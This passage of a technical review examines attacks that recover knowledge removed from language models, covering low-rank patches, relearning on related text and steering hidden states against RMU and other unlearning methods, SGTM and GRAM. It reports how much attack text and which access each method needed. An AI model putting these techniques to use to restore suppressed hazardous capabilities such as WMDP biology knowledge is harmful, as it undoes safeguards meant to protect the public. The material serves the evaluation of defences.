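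The 15-point gain may be generous. For its experiments on harder problems, the same paper takes its untrained scores from another study, which puts the same model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. Measured from there, the 13 numbers add less than four points. If one model can score 76 or 88 per cent depending on the test set-up, some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks are more convincing:

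| Numbers trained | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training just thirteen numbers gave about two-thirds of the average improvement that came from training the whole model. Those numbers take up 208 bits, the same as 26 letters of plain text. A patch of this size can't contain the answers to thousands of problems, or much of a method for solving them. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed smaller patches, and Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems, needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models. The researchers tested only mathematics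 and warn that the results may not carry over to other fields, such as science.

A patch also has less information to store when it is trained with reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per solution, whereas a written solution provides information with every token, including details that don't matter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies 320,000 bits. A rank-1 patch for Llama-3.1-8B has almost ten times that many parameters, and such patches learned as well as full fine-tuning.

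Reinforcement learning limits an attacker because it can only reward answers the model already produces now and then. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted secret numbers in the answers of a training set. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed the secrets and so earned no reward. The TinyLoRA recipe might therefore bring back knowledge a model still produces occasionally, but it is very unlikely to restore facts the model has lost.

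### How much a patch can store

To measure storage, researchers train models on random tokens. A model can predict part of any real text from its general knowledge of the language, but it can predict a random sequence only if it has stored something about that sequence. Tan and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Since $\log_2 2048=11$, a sequence contains $64\times 11=704$ bits. The stored information is the number of bits by which the trained model beats that figure:

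$$m(x)=\max\big(0,\;704+\log_2 p(x)\big)$$

If training raises the probability of a sequence from $2^{-704}$ to $2^{-100}$, the model has stored 604 bits of it. The experimenters add sequences until the total number of stored bits stops rising, then divide that total by the number of trained parameters to get the capacity in bits per parameter.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that whole models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found about 2 bits per parameter in models trained on invented biographies, which are closer to ordinary factual knowledge. Those models reached 2 bits after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Low-rank patches store slightly less per parameter than whole models. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter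 on a very small model, and 2.0 to 2.5 for rank-1 patches on two Qwen2.5 models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates of storage capacity as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the figure varies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits in a different family of transformers, also with random data. Studies of patches also disagree about how rank affects efficiency. Tan and colleagues found that higher-rank patches store more per trained parameter, while *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient. Both found that total storage rises with rank.

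With 2 and 3.6 bits as the low and high estimates, the OLMo row could store

$$8{,}192\times 2=16{,}384\ \text{bits}\approx 2.0\ \text{kB}\qquad\text{to}\qquad 8{,}192\times 3.6\approx 29{,}500\ \text{bits}\approx 3.7\ \text{kB}$$

The biographies give a sense of how many facts that is. Allen-Zhu and Li chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from lists of 67,200, 200, 300, 100 and 263 possibilities. One person's five facts therefore contain

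$$\log_2(67{,}200\times 200\times 300\times 100\times 263)\approx 46.6\ \text{bits}$$

or a little over 9 bits per fact. The table applies the same arithmetic to the TinyLoRA patch and to the rank-8 patch that Subramanian and colleagues trained on the attention matrices of OLMo-1B, which has 2.1 million numbers, or 0.16 per cent of the model.

| Patch | Numbers trained | File size at 16 bits each | Stored at 2 bits each | Stored at 3.6 bits each | Biographies at 2 bits each |
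|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA | 13 | 26 bytes | 3 bytes | 6 bytes | Less than one |
| OLMo row | 8,192 | 16 kB | 2.0 kB | 3.7 kB | About 350 |
| Rank-8 attention patch | 2.1 million | 4.2 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.94 MB | About 90,000 |

The file size is an absolute limit on how much information a patch can contain. The other columns are more likely to be too high than too low. Patches to attention matrices store less than patches to MLPs. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention patches stored 0.53 bits per trained number, compared with 2.27 for MLP patches. At 0.53 bits, the rank-8 patch would store about 140 kB, or 24,000 biographies.

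The row is in an MLP, but it can change only one output number at each token, and the frozen layers after it would have to turn that number into a choice among thousands of tokens. No one seems to have measured the capacity of a patch like this. Training for the OLMo repair also went through the passages only about twice, so that row probably stored far less than 2 kB of facts.

Whether a few kilobytes is enough depends on how much information a field contains, which is hard to estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and the English textbooks, 20.5 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. If they are right, the row could hold the facts from about 24,000 words, perhaps a few textbook chapters. The rank-8 patch could hold the facts from 6 million words, or 1.6 million at the lower figure for attention. Technical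 writing is probably denser than the average encyclopaedia article, but a patch with 2 million numbers might still hold a good part of a narrow field, though the row in the forum experiment could not.

### Access and content

A patch can bring back an answer in two ways. It restores *access* if the frozen weights still contain the answer and the patch only changes how the network uses them. It supplies *content* if the answer is stored in the patch's own numbers. Restoring access can take very little data. For example, one 16-bit number would have been enough to restore the missing weight in OLMo-1B. Supplying content takes space for every fact, so a tiny patch can restore access to a large body of knowledge but is too small to store it.

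In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, the amount of content a patch could store depended little on the model underneath. They attached the same rank-16 patch to a pretrained network and to one with random weights. After they added a single trained number to scale the outputs, the patch stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. A 13-number patch would presumably achieve nothing on a random network, because the network would have learned no mathematics for the patch to bring out.

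The estimate also gives a rough way to tell whether a patch recovered facts that survived the removal or learned them from the attacker's text. Suppose a row patch brought back 10,000 unrelated facts of 9.3 bits each, or 93,000 bits in total. That is over three times what the row could store even at 3.6 bits per number, so most of the facts must have survived. If a patch with 2 million numbers brought back the same facts, it might have learned all of them from the text, and only the comparison with a model that never learned the topic could show whether it had.

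### Limits of the estimate

Random biographies are the worst case for an attacker because a person's birthday doesn't help predict their employer. Much of what people call capability is more regular. For example, a rule for adding numbers takes few bits to state and can be used to answer any number of addition questions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of a question that a model can answer correctly without having memorized it. If the removed capability is mostly a procedure, a small patch could restore more of it than the table indicates.

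A patch can also use fewer bits for facts that the model can partly infer from what it still knows. If the model already gives a fact probability $p$, the patch needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to supply it. That is 9 bits if there are 512 equally likely answers, but 2 bits if general biology narrows them down to four. A developer who removes virology but leaves the rest of molecular biology in place therefore makes it possible to restore virology with a smaller patch.

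Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. The answer to a four-option question contains at most 2 bits, so the answers to 1,000 such questions fit in 250 bytes, and the OLMo row could in principle hold eight times as many answers. A small patch can therefore raise the score on such a test without restoring any knowledge, unless the experimenters kept the questions and close paraphrases out of its training data.

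Capacity isn't a sharp limit during training either. Thinking Machines Lab found that when the data exceed what a low-rank patch can hold, learning becomes less efficient but doesn't stop at a fixed loss. An attacker can also use a bigger patch. A rank-256 patch to the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B has 490 million parameters, which can store about 120 MB of information at 2 bits each. At that size, storage is no longer the obstacle, and the attacker's main difficulties are finding the text and training on it.

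## Recovery from models whose knowledge was suppressed by unlearning

A small patch should work best against unlearning, because it may only have to restore access to knowledge that the weights still hold. Researchers have tested this with low-rank patches, brief retraining, and changes to a model's hidden state while it runs. Most of these attacks recovered much of the unlearned knowledge, but some needed a copy of the model from before unlearning.

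### How RMU works

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) dates from 2024 and is a common standard of comparison, including in Shilov and colleagues' tests of SGTM. Its developers published it together with WMDP, a set of four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU disturbs the hidden state at one early layer whenever the model reads text on the forbidden topic, so that the later layers have little to work with. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

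$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer in the model being trained, $h_0(x)$ is the same hidden state in the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the hidden states for forget text towards $c\,u$, a long vector unrelated to the text. The second keeps the hidden states for other text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied RMU at layer 7 with $c=20$ and tried $\alpha$ from 20 to 300.

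RMU normally changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model often used for these tests, the other 29 layers keep their old weights and any facts stored in them. If the first term fell to zero, every token of forget text would produce the same hidden state, and the later layers would receive no information about the text's content. Training presumably stops well short of that, leaving a mixture of the original signal and a large added component along $u$. An attacker who removes that component, or retrains the model to stop adding it, regains access to the facts without supplying any.

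Other common methods work on the model's outputs. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update to raise the loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that is less likely to make the model unusable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), when used for unlearning, trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the correct answer. All three measure success by the model's outputs on the forget set, but this measure doesn't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that has learned not to state it.

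### Neurons that hide knowledge

The toy network from the first section shows how this can happen. It output $3x$ because one unit carried $x$ with a weight of 3 and another carried $2x$ with a weight of 0. Unlearning could make the output 0 by changing the 3 to 0. It could also keep the 3 and train the second weight to −1.5, because $3x-1.5\times 2x=0$. In the second case, the original weight is intact and an inhibitor cancels its effect.

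Yang and colleagues call such inhibitors *spurious unlearning neurons*. To look for them, they estimated the influence of each neuron $i$ on the probability $P(y\mid x)$ that the model gives the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A_i=h_i\times\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

In this formula $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron with a positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely, and one with a negative $A_i$ makes it less likely. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. Yang and colleagues found that with most methods the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. The inhibiting neurons appeared mainly in the query and key parts of the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Perhaps the unlearned model no longer connects the name in a question with the position where it would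 produce the answer.

They also tested a model unlearned by gradient difference, a form of gradient ascent that trains on the retain set as well. They read its intermediate hidden states as if they were final outputs and checked at each layer whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. A model that had lost the facts would pick the correct answer about half the time, but between layers 18 and 27 this model did so only about 20 per cent of the time. It could hardly score so far below chance unless it still held information about which answer was correct.

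This evidence is indirect. The influence scores are estimates based on gradients, and Yang and colleagues tested recovery by retraining, without ever switching off the inhibitors to see whether the answers returned. In one test they unlearned 33 questions about celebrities, retrained the model on a tenth of those it then got wrong, and tested it on the rest. The score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model treated with RMU rose from 0 to 53 per cent, but each question had three options, so guessing would give 33 per cent, and only about 20 questions were left for the test. The 53 per cent is also the model's highest score at any point in training, across three learning rates. Retraining on 1,000 unrelated instructions mostly gave scores no better than guessing, which is poor evidence that the knowledge came back.

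Their results are stronger on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the set, then make it unlearn some of those authors. Yang and colleagues used RMU to remove 40 question-answer pairs, which cut the share of the correct answers' wording that the model could reproduce from 90 to 14 per cent. Retraining on only four of the pairs brought it back to 88 per cent on the other 36. The same four pairs raised a model unlearned by gradient ascent to 49 per cent. TOFU answers repeat much of the question, so part of the gain must come from relearning the phrasing, but that alone is unlikely to have brought the RMU model so close to its original score.

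If inhibitors explain these recoveries, a patch that cancels them is bypassing an obstruction. In the toy network, adding 1.5 to the second weight brings back the output $3x$. The attacker doesn't need to know the 3, because unlearning never removed it from the network.

### Relearning with a low-rank patch

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the published experiment closest to the forum proposal. They tried to recover unlearned facts by training either a low-rank patch or the whole model, and the patch worked better.

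The researchers started from a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all of TOFU, and made it unlearn 10 of the 200 authors with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model for up to 47 steps of 16 question-answer pairs, or 752 examples including repeats. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the forgotten author's exact full name.

Neither set of training data answered the test questions. One set asked for other authors' full names in the same form as the test questions, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei?" The other asked about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, awards and other details, and even included their names. The questions about other authors worked much better. In one comparison, 23 training steps on them recovered 80 per cent of the forgotten names, while 47 steps on the questions about the forgotten authors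 recovered none.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the stock phrases that begin many TOFU answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on these phrases more than on the names after them. When the researchers supplied the answer up to the name, an unlearned model gave the correct name about 90 per cent of the time, without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning on similar questions makes the model produce the stock phrase again, and the name follows.

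Yoon and colleagues compared LoRA patches with full-parameter training on models they had made forget names by training all the weights. They report that LoRA recovered the names faster and more fully. Where they used patches for unlearning, the patches had rank 8. If the relearning patches had the same rank, they contained about 4 to 20 million trained parameters, depending on which matrices they covered, or at most 0.3 per cent of the model. The paper shows the comparison in charts without a table of recovery rates, so the size of LoRA's advantage is hard to state.

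This is the best available evidence that a small patch can beat a full repair, but the two runs also used different learning rates. LoRA's was 0.0001, 50 times the 0.000002 used for full training. LoRA generally needs a higher rate, but Thinking Machines Lab found that its best rate is only about ten times that of full fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues tried several rates for retraining their smaller models on forgotten questions, the most damaging were between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so the rate for full training here was near the lower end. With only 47 steps, a low rate could make full training look slow and incomplete.

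Yoon and colleagues suggest instead that LoRA recovers the content faster because it can change the weights only in a few directions. That may be true, but showing it would require running full training at several higher learning rates. The experiment shows that a low-rank patch is enough to recover the names quickly, but not that its small size helped or how small a patch could be and still work.

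The researchers also tested whether knowledge from pretraining could be recovered, but they did not compare patches with full training. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on trivia about other fiction, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. On ten Harry Potter questions, the model's answers sometimes scored at least as well as before the unlearning. Fine-tuning it on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages at least partly answered five of the questions. GPT-4o graded how well each reply answered the question, so replies may have earned part of their score just for having the right form.

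In another test, researchers unlearned a body of biomedical text from Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on part of a review article from that text, with the informative words replaced. In the altered version, "caravans" contained a "basilican motif", and an enzyme appeared on the surface of "kayaks". After about 24 training steps, the model answered five questions on the original passage almost as well as before the unlearning. Five questions are very few, but if the result holds more widely, someone attacking an unlearned model may not need informative text on the topic, so restricting access to such text would give little protection.

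### Steering the hidden state

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden state, or removing one from it, while the model runs. It leaves the weights alone, but some kinds of steering are equivalent to a small patch. If a matrix $W$ writes an unwanted signal along a direction $u$ of length 1, removing that direction from its output gives

$$W'=W-u\,(u^{\top}W)$$

The change is the product of a column and a row, so it is a rank-1 patch. Successful steering of this kind suggests that a very small patch might also work. However, removing a direction from the whole hidden state also removes what other matrices have added along that direction.

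Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, recovered knowledge that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed in Zephyr-7B. They subtracted the original model's weights from the unlearned model's and decomposed the difference into rank-1 components, keeping the 20 largest from each matrix that writes to the hidden state. They then ran roughly 30,000 ordinary conversations through the unlearned model to measure how closely its hidden states normally align with each component's output direction. When a new input produced an alignment outside the normal range, they removed that direction from the hidden state. The attack required no gradient steps and no text on the forgotten topic.

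A wider normal range triggers fewer interventions. With a narrower one, the method removes directions more often, including on some ordinary inputs:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Steered, flagging 0.94% of ordinary inputs | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
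| Steered, flagging 8.54% of ordinary inputs | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

The stronger setting recovered 77 per cent of the points lost in biology (25.0 of 32.5) and 39 per cent of those lost in cybersecurity (6.1 of 15.8). General knowledge hardly changed. Removing a direction cannot add knowledge of biology, so the recovered answers must have come from knowledge still in the weights. In a printed example, the removed directions came from layers 5 and 6, which fits the account that RMU disturbs a few early layers. It is less clear why cybersecurity recovered so much less.

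The same method largely failed on a model that Eldan and Russinovich had made to forget Harry Potter in 2023. They had fine-tuned Llama 2 on text in which they replaced the books' distinctive names and details. Zhong and Raghunathan could detect when this model was dealing with Harry Potter, flagging 91 per cent of its replies, but steering did not restore the facts. Asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the series, the model first placed it in a story called "Harry Huggins". After steering, the model correctly named Harry Potter and described a giant spider-like creature, but credited the books to R.L. Stine and said Aragog came from the planet Hexaria.

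Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on altered text changes the model's beliefs at a deeper level. This is plausible, because such training teaches the model different answers, while RMU only adds a disturbance. But they give only this one example and no overall score, and the steered reply was partly right. The old facts may be gone, or the false ones may be spread over more directions than the method removes. The Harry Potter recovery by Yoon and colleagues doesn't show which is true, since their model was unlearned with gradient ascent and never learned replacement facts.

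Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found their steering vectors by comparing hidden states instead of weights. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on it. They then used DPO to make the models reply "I don't know" to questions about two of TOFU's fictional authors. In a Qwen model that learned and unlearned the facts in English, the score for correct English answers fell from 93 to about 3. The hidden states changed mostly in the later layers, where the model prepares its output, and hardly at all in the early and middle layers.

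To estimate the direction of this change, they used unlearning to suppress knowledge of a different group of authors in a second copy of the model. For each layer, they averaged the difference between that copy's hidden states and those of the model before unlearning to get a vector. They then subtracted these vectors from the hidden states of the first unlearned model in three consecutive layers. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. Random vectors of the same length had a much smaller effect.

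Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers in its hidden state, so the vectors for three layers contain 10,752, more than the 8,192 in the OLMo row. The vectors came only from questions about other authors, so they cannot have contained the missing answers. Vectors from English questions also restored some answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese, so they seem to capture a general tendency to withhold answers rather than the wording of particular replies.

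The recovery rates are best cases because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of layers to steer by testing on the forgotten questions themselves. An attacker without the correct answers couldn't tune these settings as precisely. Training a model to say "I don't know" may also be unusually easy to reverse. Yoon and colleagues found that models unlearned this way regained the names within a few steps of fine-tuning, faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. However, Xiang and colleagues report that steering produces the same pattern of recovery after those two methods.

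### Which attacks needed another model

Both steering attacks required the model from before the unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan used its weights for the subtraction, while Xiang and colleagues used its hidden states, along with a second copy that they had unlearned themselves. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who has the unlearned model and knows what domain was removed, but that attacker could not calculate their vectors. These experiments are therefore better evidence that the knowledge survived than that an outsider could recover it this way.

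An attacker might find a useful direction without the earlier model, but there is little evidence for this. Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the earlier model's weights. They report this only for detecting unusual behaviour, where results ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others.

The relearning attacks are more realistic because they need only the unlearned model and some text. Yang and colleagues used a few of the forgotten questions and their answers, which an attacker might already know or could look up. Yoon and colleagues used questions that did not contain the answers, so an attacker would need to know the form of the forgotten material but not its content.

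Yoon and colleagues also ran a version of the fair test from the first section. They took a model trained on TOFU without the ten authors and fine-tuned it on the same two sets of questions. It produced none of the ten names at any checkpoint up to 47 steps. The names recovered from the unlearned models must therefore have survived in those models' weights. None of the other three papers describes a comparable attack on a model that never learned the facts.

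This control supports a limited version of the forum proposal. When unlearning has hidden the knowledge, a small intervention can be enough to recover it, even if the text used to train the intervention contains none of the answers. These experiments provide no evidence that the same intervention would work on a model that lacks the knowledge, and it recovered nothing in the one direct test.

The forgotten material was also a small set of short, simple facts from TOFU, which the models had learned through fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues caution that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently.

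## Recovery from models whose knowledge was deleted or never learned

A developer who deletes a topic from a model or filters it out of the training data, instead of unlearning it, wants to leave no hidden knowledge in the weights for an attacker to recover. In the published tests, attackers needed far more text to restore a topic after deletion than after unlearning, and retraining a model was about as hard after deletion as after filtering. But most of these attacks trained every parameter, whereas the forum proposal would train very few.

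### How SGTM confines a topic

SGTM is a form of gradient routing, a method that Alex Cloud and others proposed in 2024 to control which parameters learn from which text. Shilov and colleagues divide the parameters before training starts. In each of the 16 layers of their Wikipedia model, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 internal MLP units for the topic to be removed later. The parameters of these heads and units are the forget parameters, $\theta_f$, and all the others, including the embeddings, are the retain parameters, $\theta_r$. Based on the model's dimensions, about 4.2 million of its 254 million parameters, or 1.7 per cent, are forget parameters.

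During training, the label on a text decides which parameters take part:

| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | All | Forget parameters |
| Labelled as something else | Retain parameters | Retain parameters |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text labelled as the topic, the training program calculates the gradient for every parameter in the usual way and then overwrites the retain part with zeros:

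$$(\nabla_{\theta_f},\nabla_{\theta_r})\;\rightarrow\;(\nabla_{\theta_f},0)$$

The program sets the forget parameters $\theta_f$ to zero while the model makes its prediction on text labelled as something else. In the Wikipedia experiment, this applied to only a tenth of the non-biology text, and the model trained on the rest without labels. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

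The 2024 version of gradient routing blocked the gradient at the activations of the retained units instead. This distorted the gradients of other parameters and still let topic text change the down-projections. When Shilov and colleagues ran it on Wikipedia, its final losses matched those that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

### Why unlabelled text drifts to the forget parameters

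An unlabelled biology article can update the whole network, but according to Shilov and colleagues, the forget parameters receive most of the update. Labelled articles have already made these parameters good at biology, so a new article on the subject activates them strongly. Cloud had called this effect absorption.

Shilov and colleagues tested a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They fed it test stories without masking and compared the size of the gradient with the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories mainly updated the forget parameters, and English stories mainly updated the retain parameters. However, the retain parameters received updates of similar relative size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates, which they did not measure, matters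 as well as their size.

They also estimated how much Spanish leaked into the part of the model that was kept. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. The leak stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and was larger in smaller models.

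This measure captures only what the model can still express after the deletion, a limitation that matters for the forum proposal. If the retain parameters held some Spanish that could reach the output only with help from the forget parameters, the loss would not show it. A bypass would exploit that kind of suppressed knowledge, and finding it requires attacking the model.

### The attack on the Wikipedia model

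For the attack test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained a fourth model on all the articles, then used RMU to disrupt its hidden states on biology text.

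The researchers then fine-tuned each model in full until its biology loss was back to that of the intact model. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of a 3.7-billion-token training set, or about 137 million tokens, which gives a sense of scale:

| Model attacked | Steps | Biology tokens in the attack | Compared with the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
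| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

An attacker needs about two-thirds as much biology text as the intact model was trained on, and seven times as much as against RMU. The one-third saving does not prove that biology knowledge survived the deletion, since the saving was just as large for the strictly filtered model. It may arise because both models could already process English and had learned many related facts, and because half of every batch in the attack was biology.

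The two-thirds could be nearer a half. The batch size and number of steps in the paper's appendix multiply to 5.1 billion tokens, more than the training set contains, so the intact model may have read some articles more than once. (Padding of short articles could also explain the difference.)

The attack took little computing time, since its 350 steps were less than 4 per cent of the 9,689 steps of the same size in the original training. The obstacle for the attacker is the amount of text they have to find.

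The SGTM model also predicted general text slightly worse than the filtered models, and a worse model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, saved after 8,500 and 8,000 steps, which were no better than SGTM on general text. SGTM took about as long to retrain as the weakly filtered model, so its slightly worse predictions on general text do not explain its resistance.

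In the same check, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at the beginning of the attack, before the two curves met, which gives the forum author's view some support. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that the method removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially. A small patch might recover that knowledge, but nobody has measured how much of it there is.

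### Whether the attack could have found a bypass

The forum author argued that SGTM defends against repairing the damage but leaves a bypass open. For this experiment, the arithmetic of deletion points the other way. An MLP unit $k$ adds the following to the hidden state:

$$w^{\text{out}}_k\,\phi\big(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot x+b_k\big)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state that enters the MLP, and $\phi$ is the activation function, which usually maps 0 to 0. Deletion sets $w^{\text{in}}_k$, $b_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ to zero. The gradient for $w^{\text{out}}_k$ is proportional to the unit's activation, which is now zero. The gradients for $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $b_k$ are proportional to $w^{\text{out}}_k$, which is also zero. Fine-tuning therefore can't change any of them, and the same holds for a deleted attention head.

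The deleted parameters stayed at zero for all 350 steps of the attack, unless the experimenters refilled them with other numbers beforehand. If they stayed at zero, the model must have relearned biology entirely in the remaining parameters, which makes the attack a bypass in the sense used for the toy network in the first section. The attack took 92 million tokens.

A patch like the one in the OLMo row would have less information to use. It can use only the internal values of one MLP, and the values of the 64 deleted units are always zero. The other 4,032 units would already have to contain the biology, but they were never trained on text labelled as biology, so any biology in them came from articles that the classifier had labelled as something else.

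A small patch might need fewer than 92 million tokens. Gradient descent doesn't always find the quickest route to recovery, and Yoon and colleagues' low-rank patches recovered unlearned names faster than full training did, though at a much higher learning rate. Shilov and colleagues trained the whole model in every attack, so they didn't test low-rank or sparse patches.

The closest thing in their paper to a small patch is a calibration step. Deleting parameters can make a model assign absurdly low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss but reveals little about what the model knows. Before measuring the loss, the researchers therefore trained 50,257 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, on biology and other text, and added them to the model's output scores. This is six times as many numbers as the OLMo row contains, yet the biology loss after deletion remained at a level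 an intact model reaches with about 1 per cent of its training.

The test was mild because this kind of adjustment makes a word more or less likely in every context, and because the training gave other text 100 times the weight of biology text. The test excludes only the crudest bypass, in which the model retains its knowledge of biology but has become less likely to use the vocabulary.

Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models are orders of magnitude smaller than leading systems and too small for tests such as WMDP to be very informative, so the researchers rely on loss. Wikipedia biology is also a much larger share of the training text than a dangerous speciality would be, which affects how much text an attacker would need. If retraining takes about two-thirds of the original text, and the original text on some narrow technique came to only a million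 tokens, the attacker would need about 670,000.

### Separate modules for separate domains

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), keeps each topic in its own small MLPs, which sit beside the main one in every layer. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are on:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the main MLP, which is always on, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 for each of the others. On a batch of virology text, the main MLP and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The update always changes the module, but it changes the shared parameters only with a probability that the developer chooses. On general text, the training program occasionally switches on a random module, so that the rest of the network works equally well with or without it.

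In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained on scientific papers, that probability was one half. About half of the labelled virology batches therefore also trained the shared parameters, which never happens in SGTM. A bypass would seem more likely to work here, yet the attack recovered little.

Roland and colleagues express each loss as a compute ratio, the fraction of a normal model's training after which it had reached the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts a topic as well as one trained on everything. They report exact figures for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, from which they removed topics such as alien encounters. The attack fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages per topic, about 33,000 tokens:

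| Method | Ratio on removed topics | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank patches, switched off | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models start at 0.78 because children's stories are so similar that a model can predict most of a story about aliens without having been trained on any. GRAM scores close to filtering before and after the attack, while MaxEnt recovers almost completely. The low-rank method looks best in the table, but its models were also worse at ordinary stories (0.84, against 0.96 for filtering), so the comparison makes it look better than it is.

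The ordering was similar in the 800-million-parameter model, where the removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The attack used about half a million tokens per domain, a little over 1 per cent of the 40 million in the training data. Shilov and colleagues continued their attack until the biology knowledge had returned. Roland and colleagues stopped at a fixed budget, which they say represents a limited adversary, and they expect more text to produce partial recovery even in filtered models. Their result shows that a short attack gains no more when a module has been deleted than when the model never saw the topic, but not how much text a full recovery would take.

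They repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind on the removed domains, and the attack restored less. But the amount of training text grew with the model, while the attack always used half a million tokens. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, with each domain at a quarter of 1 per cent of the text, the smallest model would have 2.5 million tokens of virology and the largest 250 million. The attack would then use a fifth as much text as the smallest model's virology data, but only a five-hundredth as much as the largest model's. Roland and colleagues point to the same effect. The trend is therefore little guide to what an attacker who also scales up could restore. The results for the two largest sizes also come from one training run each.

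Roland and colleagues note in a blog post about the work that the bigger models are still better than the smaller ones at the removed domains in absolute terms. The bigger models have a lower compute ratio because normal models improve even more with size.

GRAM has a large advantage over data filtering when half the labels are missing. Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains for GRAM, compared with 0.85 for filtering. However, they dropped the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. They list these systematic errors as an open question.

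### Low-rank patches as carriers of a new domain

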